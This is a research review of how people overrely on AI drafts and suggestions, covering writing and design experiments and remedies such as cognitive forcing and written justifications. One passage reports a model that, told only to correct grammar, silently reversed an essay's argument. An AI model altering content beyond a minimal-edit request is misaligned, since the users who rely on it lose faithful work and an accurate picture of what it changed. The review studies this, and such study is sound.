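The trial provides little evidence about overreliance, because the moderator would not stop the clock until the design matched the picture. Participants also didn't have to search for ideas, since they knew exactly what the result should look like. That may be why AI saved time here but added time in Hou and colleagues' experiments, where people had to decide what to make. The tools and participants also differed, so the cause is uncertain.

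### When is an early AI design good enough?

The best evidence that novices benefit from AI comes from the poster experiment, where novices made more novel and more relevant posters with AI. Those who had AI only at the idea stage did at least as well as those who had it only for execution. Starting from an AI image is therefore a reasonable choice for someone with no design training and one evening to make a flyer.

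However, the final posters in that experiment averaged only about 2.5 out of 7 for novelty and relevance. A novice's poster could be better than anything they would have made alone and still have faults that another ten minutes would fix. Accepting it with those faults would be overreliance, even though using AI was the right decision.

 

The narrowing effect of an early image matters more for some jobs than for others. A school loses nothing if its flyer looks like one from a school two towns away. But a bakery that wants a memorable logo has good reason to look past the first few images, because other bakeries may type similar words into the same generator and get similar pictures.

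Unlike people copying a picture through repeated prompts, novices often can't see what is wrong with a layout, so their revisions may not improve it.

A better test would have experts rate the AI's first image, the novice's final design and a version a professional had spent ten minutes improving. If the professional's version were much better than the final design, the novice would have left serious faults in place.

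## What happens to written work when people keep the AI's draft?

People who keep most of an AI's draft often save time, and readers tend to rate the result at least as highly as what those people would have written alone. But the text may sound less like the writer and more like what other people produce with the same tool. Whether keeping the draft counts as overreliance depends partly on how much the writer's voice and originality matter for the job.

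### Measuring how much of a draft survives

Researchers can measure how much of the AI's draft remains in the final text, or how much of the final text is new. Suppose a parent asks a chatbot for a letter to the council about a dangerous road crossing, keeps eight of the draft's ten sentences and adds twelve about accidents there. The parent kept 80% of the draft but wrote 60% of the letter.

*AI-Assisted Scientific Assessment* (2026) presents a case study of a climate change report that experts edited from an AI's draft. The experts kept most of the AI's sentences, at least in meaning, but the final version was longer, and most of its sentences were new. The paper calls the share of AI sentences kept *retention* and the share of new sentences in the final version *intervention*.

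Counting only exact wording gives lower figures. *Structure for Reading, Prose for Writing* (2026) describes a professional who used an AI's draft to answer a form's questions about a product. The professional kept only 7.9% of the AI's text word for word, though that text made up 20.5% of the final answers. The professional reused some technical descriptions but rewrote the answers about prices. The count excludes the form's own questions because they appeared in both versions.

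Researchers can't tell from these figures, or from edit distance, whether the writer was right to keep the text, so they also need ratings of its quality. They measure voice by asking writers whether the text sounds like them, or by using software to compare its style with the writer's other work. Similar software can measure how alike different people's texts are in style or meaning.

### Unedited ChatGPT text in 2023

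*Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Noy and Zhang, 2023) reports an experiment from early 2023 in which marketers, managers and other professionals did two writing tasks typical of their jobs, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first task, a random half learned to use ChatGPT and could use it on the second. Experienced people in the same jobs graded the work from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used ChatGPT. Most participants earned more for higher grades.

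In a later version of the paper, covering 453 people, Noy and Zhang report that access to ChatGPT cut the average time by 40%, from 27 minutes to about 16, and raised quality by 18%. In the group with access, 33% said they submitted ChatGPT's first output without editing it, and 53% said they edited it. (These add up to more than the 80% who used ChatGPT, so they may be percentages of its users.)

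The first version of the paper, from March 2023, reported that 68% submitted the output unedited. The two versions differ less on what people did, which the researchers recorded by saving each person's text every minute. In the later version, people who reported editing were active for an average of 3.3 minutes after pasting in a large block of text, and most were active for two minutes or less. Much of the editing was superficial, such as replacing a placeholder or moving a sentence.

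Editing ChatGPT's drafts didn't improve the grades. The work people submitted after using ChatGPT scored no higher on average than raw ChatGPT output that the researchers gave to the same kind of graders. People who edited for longer didn't get better grades either, though this is weaker evidence because they may have started with worse drafts.

Accepting the draft was a sensible choice for many participants, especially the weaker writers. People with low grades on the first task gained one to two points on the second, while people with high grades kept their grades. Both groups saved about 10 minutes.

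But the tasks suited ChatGPT unusually well. Noy and Zhang acknowledge that the tasks called for clear, fairly generic writing and did not require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. In a survey two weeks later, about a third of the people who weren't using ChatGPT at work said it wasn't useful in their job, mostly because it lacked this kind of knowledge. A grader from outside the company could give an unedited email about a real employee a good grade and miss a mistake that any colleague would notice.

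### Light editing of scientific abstracts

In *Accepted with Minor Revisions*, Hazra, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how people edit more specialised text. They asked 297 people with a background in computer science to edit three abstracts each (the short summaries at the start of research papers). They randomly assigned people to edit either the published abstracts or versions written by GPT-4o, and told only some of them which kind they had. Everyone could see key passages from the papers. The researchers then chose one of each person's abstracts at random and paid a $15 bonus if at least two of three reviewers accepted it.

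| Abstract | Average characters changed | Accepted by reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Human-written, source hidden | 310 | 73.0% |
| Human-written, source disclosed | 248 | 73.6% |
| AI-written, source hidden | 245 | 70.6% |
| AI-written, source disclosed | 210 | 77.3% |

When people didn't know the source, they changed about 65 fewer characters, or roughly ten words, in the AI's abstracts than in the human ones. Reviewers accepted AI and human abstracts at similar rates.

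People with undergraduate or master's degrees changed the AI's abstracts less than the human-written ones, while people with doctorates changed them more. Hazra and colleagues suggest that experienced academics recognise the quirks of AI writing, while others take its smoothness as a sign of quality. This is plausible, but the doctorate holders may also have spent time on changes that reviewers didn't care about. Comparing the two groups' acceptance rates would help show which group judged the drafts better.

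People seem to have made fewer edits to the AI's abstracts because they found them easier to read. They rated the AI's abstracts at 73 out of 100 for readability and the human-written ones at 68, and they made fewer changes to abstracts they found readable. Readability also accounted for nearly half of the extra confidence they had in their edited versions of the AI's abstracts. Trust in AI and experience with it made little difference to how much they edited. However, people rated readability after editing, so some may have called a text readable because they had changed little of it.

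People made fewer changes to the AI's abstracts and did about as well with reviewers, so editing lightly may have been sound judgement. The experiment can't show whether their edits were worthwhile, because reviewers never saw the AI's abstracts unedited.

The scoring may partly explain why abstracts with more edits were accepted more often. Reviewers compared each edited abstract with the published one, and the researchers counted a tie as a rejection. Someone who sensibly left a published abstract alone would probably have got a tie and lost the bonus.

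Hazra and colleagues also suggest that people edit AI text more effectively when they know its source. Acceptance rose from 70.6% to 77.3% when people knew the source, but chance could explain the difference (p = 0.081). Those people also made slightly fewer changes on average, so more editing can't explain any improvement.

### Does edited text still sound like the writer?

For wedding vows or an apology, sounding like yourself may matter more than a stranger's high rating. Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, studied 81 people doing this kind of writing. Each person chose six tasks from a list of eight, wrote some of the texts alone and edited an AI's draft for the others. The AI based its drafts on details the person supplied. People had to spend at least two minutes on each draft but didn't have to change anything.

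The researchers used software to compare the style of the edited texts with the same person's unassisted writing and with AI writing. Editing brought the drafts about half a standard deviation closer to the person's own style, but the edited texts were still about 1.4 standard deviations closer to AI writing than to the person's own. They also resembled other people's edited texts more than the person's own unassisted writing.

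The writers didn't seem to notice this gap. They rated the edited texts and the texts they had written alone as equally typical of their style. Their ratings correlated only weakly with the software's scores (r = 0.244), accounting for about 6% of the variation.

People removed well-known signs of AI writing, such as long dashes, and replaced words they wouldn't use, such as changing "assistance" to "help", but they may have missed less obvious patterns. Alternatively, the software may measure features that people don't think of as part of their style.

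The software may also have underestimated how much the edited texts sounded like their writers, because people did different tasks with and without AI. It might have compared someone's wedding vows with their own apology letter, and most people write those differently. A better test would be to ask friends or relatives whether the edited text sounds like the writer. If they can't tell it from the writer's own work, the traces the software detects may not matter.

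Some people also checked the content while changing the style. They reported correcting facts in about 31% of the edited texts. Afterwards, 58 of the 81 said they would prefer to edit an AI's draft for this kind of writing, 20 said they would rather write alone, and three said they would use the AI's text as it was.

### Essays about money and happiness

People who let an AI do most of the writing report losing some of their voice. Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, asked 100 people to write an essay on whether money leads to happiness. They gave 55 of them, chosen at random, access to GPT-4o mini, to use as much or as little as they liked. The other 45 wrote without it.

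The researchers divided the people with AI access into 28 light users and 27 heavy users. Light users said the AI had written less than 40% of their text, and their chat records supported this. Twelve of them hadn't let it write any of the essay.

Heavy AI users rated their essays as less creative and much less in their own voice than people who wrote without AI did, but they were about as satisfied with them. Light users' ratings were similar to those of people who wrote without AI. Heavy users' essays were also similar to one another in meaning, while light users' essays were about as varied as those written without AI.

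The share of essays that took no side was 68.9% higher among heavy AI users than among people without AI. This is a relative increase, so if 30 in 100 essays written without AI took no side, about 51 in 100 by heavy users would.

These differences don't prove that heavy use caused the changes, because people chose how much to use the AI. Someone with no strong opinion about money and happiness might have been more willing to let the AI write the essay, and might have written a neutral one without it. Comparing everyone who had access with everyone who didn't would avoid this problem, but it would measure the effect of access instead of heavy use.

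Abdulhai and colleagues also provide better evidence that AI can change what a text argues. They took 86 essays about self-driving cars that students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and revised using an expert's feedback. They gave three AI models the same first drafts and feedback. The students' revisions changed the meaning of their essays only a little, and in many different directions. The AI revisions changed the meaning more, and in a similar direction each time, even when the researchers asked for minimal edits.

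In one essay, a student argued that America wasn't ready for self-driving cars because the benefits did not outweigh the drawbacks. Claude Haiku, one of the models, was told to correct only the grammar, but its version said that the drawbacks did not outweigh the benefits and still concluded that America wasn't ready. A student who handed that in would be overrelying on the AI by any definition, since rereading two sentences would expose the contradiction. But nobody had to decide whether to accept these edits, so the analysis can't show how often people would miss such a mistake.

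### Better stories that are more alike

A text can be good on its own and still be too similar to other people's, as AI-assisted designs can be. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, tested this with 293 people who wrote eight-sentence adventure stories. They randomly offered each writer no AI help, one story idea from GPT-4, or up to five. Each idea was three sentences long, and writers couldn't copy and paste it, so the experiment is more about starting from an AI's idea than keeping its draft. Another 600 people rated the stories from 1 to 9 before learning which writers had used AI.

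| Change compared with no AI | One idea offered | Up to five ideas offered |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty rating | +5.4% | +8.1% |
| Usefulness rating | +3.7% | +9.0% |
| Similarity to other stories in the group (out of 100) | +0.87 | +0.72 |

The usefulness rating covered whether a story suited young readers and could become a published book. The gains were modest. The average novelty rating, for example, rose from about 3.8 to 4.2 when writers could get up to five ideas. People who had scored low on a short creativity test gained the most, while those with the highest scores gained almost nothing.

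The increase in similarity was also modest, about a tenth of the range among stories written without AI. It probably came from the AI's ideas, because stories by people who could use AI were about 5% closer to those ideas than other people's stories.

Each writer gets a better-rated story by using AI, but readers get a narrower range of stories. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a *social dilemma*, where each person does better by making a choice that leaves the group worse off when everyone makes it.

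The ratings may not reflect some of the harm to individual writers, because each person rated only six stories, two on each of three topics. A rater could find a plot about a hidden treasure map original without knowing that 20 other writers had used it. An editor who read all the stories might rate it lower. If so, using AI would become less of an advantage as more writers did it.

### What editing does for variety

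Later experiments gave people more freedom to use AI for whole drafts. For *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, Jo and Raghavan (2026) ran two preregistered trials in which 200 people wrote short stories and 400 wrote product pitches for a camera. They randomly assigned half of each group to use GPT-5 mini at least once. Of these, 91% of the story writers and 83% of the pitch writers asked it for at least one complete draft.

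The AI's full drafts were very similar to one another, and many of the stories began with "I woke up". People's changes and further requests made the final texts much more varied. But on most measures, these texts were still more alike than those written without AI, even though everyone writing a story first had up to five minutes to plan it without AI.

Jo and Raghavan also varied people's goals. They told half to stand out and gave bonuses for the most original work. The others could earn a bonus for meeting a standard of technical quality. Among people with AI, those rewarded for originality kept less of the AI's exact wording, and their texts were more varied. This difference was statistically reliable for the pitches but not for the stories. The more original texts scored somewhat lower on technical quality.

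Much of the variety seems to have come from people's own edits rather than from extra prompting. In the story trial, people rewarded for originality spent up to 50% more time writing prompts without a matching gain in variety. In the pitch trial, they put little extra effort into prompts but gained much more variety. People with more experience of AI tended to keep more of its suggestions and produce more similar texts.

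The stage at which people contribute may also matter. In *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), people and AI systems produced stories in six steps: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. A different person or AI did each step. Stories made entirely by AI got higher creativity ratings than those made entirely by people, but were less varied.

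The researchers then gave people one role and left the rest to AI. When people wrote the plan, the stories were more varied than the all-AI ones and just as creative. When people revised the stories, they were also more varied but were rated less creative. People more often removed or transformed parts of a story, while the AI tended to keep and elaborate on what was there.

This suggests that non-experts who want a distinctive story may do better to bring their own idea than to rewrite the AI's draft at the end. But each arrangement produced only about 20 to 30 sets of stories, and nobody worked on their own idea all the way to the finished text. A person who knew what they had meant to say might revise more successfully.

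### One good text or many different ones

In these experiments, editing seems to improve variety and voice more than rated quality. Noy and Zhang's participants did not raise the grades of ChatGPT's drafts by editing them, and Li and colleagues' participants lowered the creativity ratings of the AI's work by revising it. But editing restored much of the variety in Jo and Raghavan's trials and some of the writer's style in Baumler and colleagues' study, benefits that a researcher could miss by looking only at average ratings.

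A loss of variety hardly matters for a single letter to the council, as with a school flyer. The parent should check the facts about the crossing and can reasonably keep the AI's wording. But if 200 parents send nearly identical letters, the council may take them less seriously than 200 different ones.

The conflict is sharper when readers compare texts directly. Suppose 300 students apply for a scholarship and most use a chatbot to draft their essays. Each essay may be better than the student could have written alone, but a committee that reads all 300 will soon recognise the same opening and cautious conclusion. A student with an unusual story would then have a good reason to rewrite the AI's draft, even if someone who read only that essay would have rated the draft just as highly.

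## What gets people to check or revise?

Asking people to write down a reason before they accept or reject an AI's suggestion has produced the most encouraging results so far. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) found that students who had to do this accepted far fewer flawed suggestions than other students, and about as many sound ones. Making an answer easier to check, or having people think before they see it, can also reduce overreliance, but some of these remedies may lead people to reject right answers.

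People also checked more in the maze experiments when they earned more for right answers, and in the puzzle experiments when they got both pay and feedback. Few chatbot users are paid for being right, so researchers have mostly tried changing the tool instead.

### How a cautious step can reduce accuracy

Getting people to accept fewer AI answers, whether right or wrong, can leave them with more mistakes. Suppose an AI answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 90 right, and rejecting an answer means giving the opposite one. If people reject 10% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, they add 9 mistakes and fix 1, so they end up with 18 mistakes instead of 10.

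| | Right answers accepted (of 90) | Wrong answers rejected (of 10) | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra step: people accept 90% of all answers | 81 | 1 | 82% |
| A step that lowers all acceptance to 70% | 63 | 3 | 66% |
| A step that lowers only the acceptance of wrong answers, to 50% | 81 | 5 | 86% |

The step in the second row cuts overreliance from 90% to 70%, but it prevents two mistakes and causes 18.

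In general, let p be the chance that the AI is right, a the drop in the share of wrong answers accepted, and b the drop in the share of right answers accepted. On yes-or-no questions, the step improves accuracy only when

(1 − p)a > pb

If the AI is right half the time, a only has to be larger than b, but if it is right 90% of the time, a has to be more than nine times b. On questions with many possible answers, the ratio of a to b has to be higher still, because someone who rejects a wrong answer may not find the right one.

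### Making the answer easier to check

A good explanation, such as a highlighted path through a large maze, can help people confirm right answers as well as catch wrong ones. It is therefore less likely than a delay or a warning to reduce acceptance of both.

In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025) tested partial explanations, which leave some of the work to the reader. They were concerned that explanations can make people careless. Partial explanations are a form of *cognitive forcing*, which means designing a tool so that people have to think before they see or accept its output.

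In the first study, 264 people looked for the shortest route through a network whose links had different lengths. In the second, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. In both studies, the AI suggested an answer each time, with a full explanation, a partial one or none.

People accepted fewer wrong suggestions with a partial explanation than with none, and fewest with a full one. So there is little reason to withhold part of an explanation if the aim is to catch errors. The cost-benefit account would predict that full explanations work better than partial ones, because filling in the gaps makes checking take more effort.

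People who scored high on need for cognition benefited more from the explanations and performed better. That is a drawback in a remedy for unchecked acceptance, because people who dislike effortful thinking probably need the most help.

De Jong and colleagues also argue for comparing explanations on easy and hard tasks, which researchers often fail to do. The kind of difficulty probably matters too, since anyone can add up the distances along a route, but not everyone can tell whether a grammar rule is real.

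People would probably keep using explanations that save them effort, since they gave up pay for them in the maze experiments.

### Making people think first

Cognitive forcing comes from medicine, where doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" to avoid settling on a diagnosis too quickly. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied the idea to AI advice before chatbots were in general use. They showed 199 online workers photos of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. The workers chose both ingredients from lists of about ten.

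A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them by showing the cut in carbohydrates and the similarity in flavour. It identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestions immediately, sometimes with a note of the AI's confidence. Others used one of three forcing designs: they had to click a button to see the suggestion, give their own answer first, or wait 30 seconds while the AI appeared to process the photo. Another group worked without AI.

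When the AI was wrong about which ingredient to remove, people who saw its suggestion immediately followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for people with a forcing step. The table shows how often people made the right choices.

| | No AI | AI shown immediately | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient removed: all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient removed: AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
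| Both choices right: all questions | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right: AI was wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

Forcing steps more than tripled the share of people who removed the right ingredient when the AI was wrong. But people given these steps still did much worse in those cases than people who had no AI, and the steps did not improve accuracy across all the questions.

Some of the benefit probably disappeared because people also rejected good advice. Based on a rough estimate from the averages, when the AI was right, people with a forcing step removed the right ingredient about 67% of the time, compared with about 72% for people who saw the suggestion immediately. Chance could explain this difference, but if it is real, the same behaviour with an AI that was right 95% of the time would lower accuracy by about four percentage points.

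Buçinca and colleagues found no reliable differences between the three forcing designs, so they can't say whether it is better to make people wait or to make them answer first.

The participants weren't nutritionists, and the full task was hard for them. Forcing steps helped less with the full task than with the first choice alone, because people often rejected the wrong ingredient and then failed to find the best replacement. Answering first should help a tenant like Dev, who doubted a right answer, more than one like Carla, who could only guess.

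### Who benefits, and who dislikes it

Buçinca and colleagues conclude that forcing steps mostly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking, a trait called need for cognition. Among the half of participants who scored higher on this trait, the share who followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient fell from 77% to 57%. Among the other half, it fell from 50% to 37%, a drop that chance could explain.

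The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. When the AI was wrong, the upper half's rate of removing the right ingredient rose from 8% to 29%, and the lower half's rose nearly as much, from 9% to 26%. The gap is clearer in the rate of getting both choices right, which rose from 2% to 11% in the upper half and from 3% to 6% in the lower. The researchers analysed the two halves separately, so the results don't show that one gained reliably more than the other.

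The upper half also followed the AI's wrong choice more often than the lower half. This seems to conflict with Shaw and Nave's finding that people high in need for cognition were more likely to override a chatbot when it was wrong. But people in the lower half made many more mistakes of their own, so they often disagreed with the AI without being right.

Buçinca and colleagues also emphasise that people were less satisfied with the forcing designs. People rated these designs as more complex than the others (2.95 out of 5, compared with 2.64). They were also slightly less inclined to want to use them frequently (3.62, compared with 3.78), but chance could explain that difference. Only the upper half liked and trusted the forcing designs reliably less.

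The researchers point out that when the AI was wrong, people did better with the systems they liked and trusted less. But someone who distrusts an AI will reject more of its errors whatever the design, so this doesn't prove that a step has to be unpleasant to be effective. Still, it would be hard to persuade people as impatient as many of those in Qiao and colleagues' colouring experiment to accept a 30-second wait.

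### Asking for a written reason

Tao and colleagues tested written reasons during an activity in a university data science course. Students spent up to 20 minutes writing a proposal to test an idea about teaching with data. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 then gave each student eight suggestions for improving the proposal, and the students chose which ones the AI should carry out.

Four of the suggestions were deliberately flawed. One cited a made-up or misapplied theory with fake references, one recommended irrelevant data, one misinterpreted possible results, and one proposed a structure that didn't suit a proposal. All students saw a note that AI can make mistakes.

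The researchers randomly assigned 65 students to accept or reject each suggestion separately, and another 64 to do the same and give a short written reason each time.

| | Separate decisions | Separate decisions with reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed suggestions accepted | 65% | 41% |
| Sound suggestions accepted | 81% | 86% (chance could explain the difference) |
| Students who accepted all eight | 30.8% | 15.6% |

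The share of decisions in which students correctly accepted a sound suggestion or rejected a flawed one rose from 58% to about 73%. Acceptance of flawed suggestions fell for all four kinds of flaw. Unlike the forcing steps in the meal experiment, this remedy shows no sign of making people reject good advice.

Making students decide on each suggestion separately seemed to have little effect on how many accepted everything. In a third group of 62 students, who could accept everything with one choice, 32.3% did so, compared with 30.8% of students who had to make eight separate decisions without giving reasons. Students who gave reasons were less likely to accept everything than those who made separate decisions without giving reasons (p = 0.068), but the evidence for this is weaker than for the fall in flawed suggestions accepted.

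The experiment can't show that reasoning itself caused the improvement. The extra time spent writing a reason may have helped, or students may have taken the request as a hint that some suggestions were bad. Tao and colleagues argue against the second explanation because students didn't become more suspicious of sound suggestions. They propose separating the effect of reasoning from that of time by adding a comparison group that writes something equally long without evaluating the suggestion.

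Many of the reasons students gave were shallow. They accepted flawed suggestions with comments such as "worth adding" and "it's reasonable", and some gave the same reason for rejecting every flawed suggestion. Others repeated the AI's claims about benefits, such as better flow.

Students also rejected some suggestions for the wrong reason. Only 14 of those who rejected the suggestion with the made-up theory mentioned a factual problem. Another 18 objected solely because the theory contradicted their argument or was irrelevant to it. These 18 might have accepted an equally false theory that supported their argument.

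Some students caught the false theory because they knew the subject, and others looked it up. A non-expert on a hard task might be unable to do either, and might write a sincere reason for accepting a false answer. Tao and colleagues suspect that written reasons mostly help people who already know enough to use them, but they couldn't check this because their survey was anonymous and they hadn't tested students' knowledge beforehand. More specific questions, such as "Does this source exist?", might help people who don't know what to look for.

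Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a current model would normally produce, so the 65% and 41% figures are not estimates of everyday behaviour. The researchers also didn't rate the revised proposals, so they can't say how much better the finished work was.

### Questions about the AI's plan

A long draft is harder to judge than a single suggestion, so some AI tools first show the steps they plan to take, which lets people spot a misunderstanding early. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested questions meant to make people examine such plans. Their 214 participants reviewed plans and drafts for five writing tasks, including summarizing product reviews, writing a persuasive essay and tidying council minutes. Three of the plans contained an error that carried over into the draft.

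Everyone first rated how ready the AI's work was to use. The researchers had randomly assigned them to one of four groups:

- **Assumptions (45 people).** They picked a step in the plan and said what the AI must have assumed.
- **What if (50 people).** They picked the most important step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both (59 people).** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
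- **Control (60 people).** They just clicked "Proceed".

People then rated the work again and wrote feedback. If the feedback didn't mention an error in the work, the researchers counted that as overreliance.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, a statistically significant difference. No group differed reliably from the control group, so the claim that questions about assumptions reduce overreliance needs more support, although they seem to work better than what-if questions. None of the questions appeared to make people reject good work.

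The control group may have been unusually careful because its members also had to rate the work twice and write feedback, with a possible bonus for doing it well. Someone who gets a draft from a chatbot at work has none of these reasons to be careful, so the questions might make more difference there.

Ghosh and colleagues also used a statistical model to adjust for differences between people and tasks, and its results contradict the unadjusted ones. In the unadjusted results, the assumptions group judged the work most accurately and the what-if group least accurately. The model reversed the order of all four groups. It also implied that people were more accurate on tasks that contained errors, when the unadjusted results show the opposite. One possible explanation for both reversals is that the model was predicting mistakes instead of correct judgements. If so, its results strengthen the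 case for the assumptions questions, but if not, they suggest that the questions made people less accurate.

The questions did not reliably change people's overall mental load, but answering both kinds took more mental effort than answering only the kind about assumptions. People rated the combination as more helpful than either kind alone even though it didn't reliably reduce their errors, so how helpful a step feels is a poor guide to whether it works.

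Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who tried the assumptions questions, the what-if questions and no questions. For everyday tools, five wanted the assumptions questions, three the what-if questions, two both and two neither. One person said the what-if questions "interrupted my thought process". These answers suggest that some people would accept such questions, but they gave them after an hour of paid participation.

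### Showing how much of the AI's text remains

People may not notice how much of their writing they have taken from an AI. Welzel and Vincent built an editor where writers paste in any AI text they have consulted, and bars beside the draft show how similar it is to that text as they write.

Four university students tried the editor, thinking aloud as they wrote three paragraphs on a topic of their choice. One saw a bar jump after pasting in some text, and another tried to lower the bars. A third said, "I could rely more on it from what I'm seeing on the panel". Awareness can therefore lead people to use more AI text as well as less, which may be fine if the text is good.

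Welzel and Vincent tested the editor without a control group, so there is no evidence yet that it changes how people write. Their experiment with 47 people did not include the editor. They describe the editor trial as an initial exploration.

The bars also measure similarity, not accuracy, so they fall when a student rewords a false claim. The editor could help someone who is supposed to write their own essay or who wants to keep their own voice. It won't help a non-expert find a factual error, and it could encourage people to disguise copied text instead of checking it. Writers also have to paste in the AI's text themselves, which people in a hurry may not bother to do.

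### DesignerlyLoop

A designer may dislike an AI's proposal without knowing which part of its reasoning to change. *DesignerlyLoop* (Wang, Tong and colleagues, 2025) introduces a tool that displays a project as two connected diagrams. One contains the designer's goals and ideas, and the other breaks the AI's reasoning about an idea into separate steps. Designers can edit, delete or regenerate a single step without starting again.

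Wang and colleagues tested DesignerlyLoop against a control, a simpler diagramming tool. Twenty people with design experience spent 30 minutes with each, working on the same open-ended problem, such as how to make waiting in public spaces more pleasant. Half used DesignerlyLoop first. Both tools used the same language model and instructions, so the comparison is a fairly good test of the effect of being able to inspect and rearrange the AI's reasoning.

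| Average rating | DesignerlyLoop | Simpler tool |
|---|---|---|
| Overall quality (experts) | 4.05 | 3.78 |
| Usefulness (experts) | 3.03 | 2.62 |
| Novelty (experts) | 5.10 | 4.79 (chance could explain the difference) |
| Trust in the AI (participants) | 15.9 | 12.6 |
| Mental load (participants) | 9.4 | 11.8 (chance could explain the difference) |

The gains in expert ratings were modest. Experts scored usefulness by estimating how important the need was, and how widely and how often people would use the design. Nobody had built the designs, so these scores are partly guesses.

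The study can't show whether DesignerlyLoop reduces overreliance, because the researchers didn't plant errors or count how many poor suggestions people accepted. People trusted the AI more when they could see its reasoning. This is good if the reasoning was sound, but the model writes the steps too, and plausible steps can still lead to a bad idea.

Wang and colleagues found almost the same correlation between how much people relied on AI and how highly they rated quality with DesignerlyLoop (0.41) as with the simpler tool (0.44). These figures don't support the researchers' suggestion that the quality of the results depended less on reliance on AI with DesignerlyLoop.

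DesignerlyLoop might not suit a parent making a flyer. Nearly all the participants had at least two years of design experience, and one warned that exploring many branches could slow down work that needs a quick decision. But participants rated DesignerlyLoop easier to use than the simpler tool (77.6 versus 69 out of 100), so giving people more to inspect doesn't have to make a tool unpleasant.

### When is an extra step worth the time?

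The total time a checking step adds depends on how often people use it, and its benefit depends on how many errors there are to catch. In Tao and colleagues' experiment, students who didn't accept everything typically took about two minutes to make all eight decisions without written reasons and about five minutes with them. The difference is roughly 22 seconds per suggestion, or 37 minutes per 100.

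If half of the 100 suggestions were flawed, as in the experiment, students who gave reasons would accept 12 fewer flawed ones and spend about three extra minutes for each one they avoided. If only five were flawed and students behaved the same way, they would accept 1.2 fewer and spend about half an hour for each one avoided. Half an hour may be worth spending to keep a fake reference out of a thesis, but not to avoid a clumsy sentence in a flyer.

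Buçinca and colleagues propose using forcing steps only in the few cases where they are likely to improve the decision. For example, a chatbot could require users to give a reason before they send a legal letter, but not before they change its font. It could also require a reason when the AI is uncertain, much as the SUV search tool marked doubtful measurements in red. This would save time, but the system would have to identify which of its answers are likely to be wrong, and people may check unmarked answers less.

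People may also stop taking a checking step seriously once they are used to it. In a doctoral thesis that included experiments with lay users, Zhang found that people were especially likely to overrely on AI after repeated use. The meal experiment lasted only about 15 minutes, the one with AI plans about an hour, and the one with written reasons a single class activity. Some students repeated the same reason within eight suggestions, so people who have to justify every decision for months may end up giving a stock reason each time.
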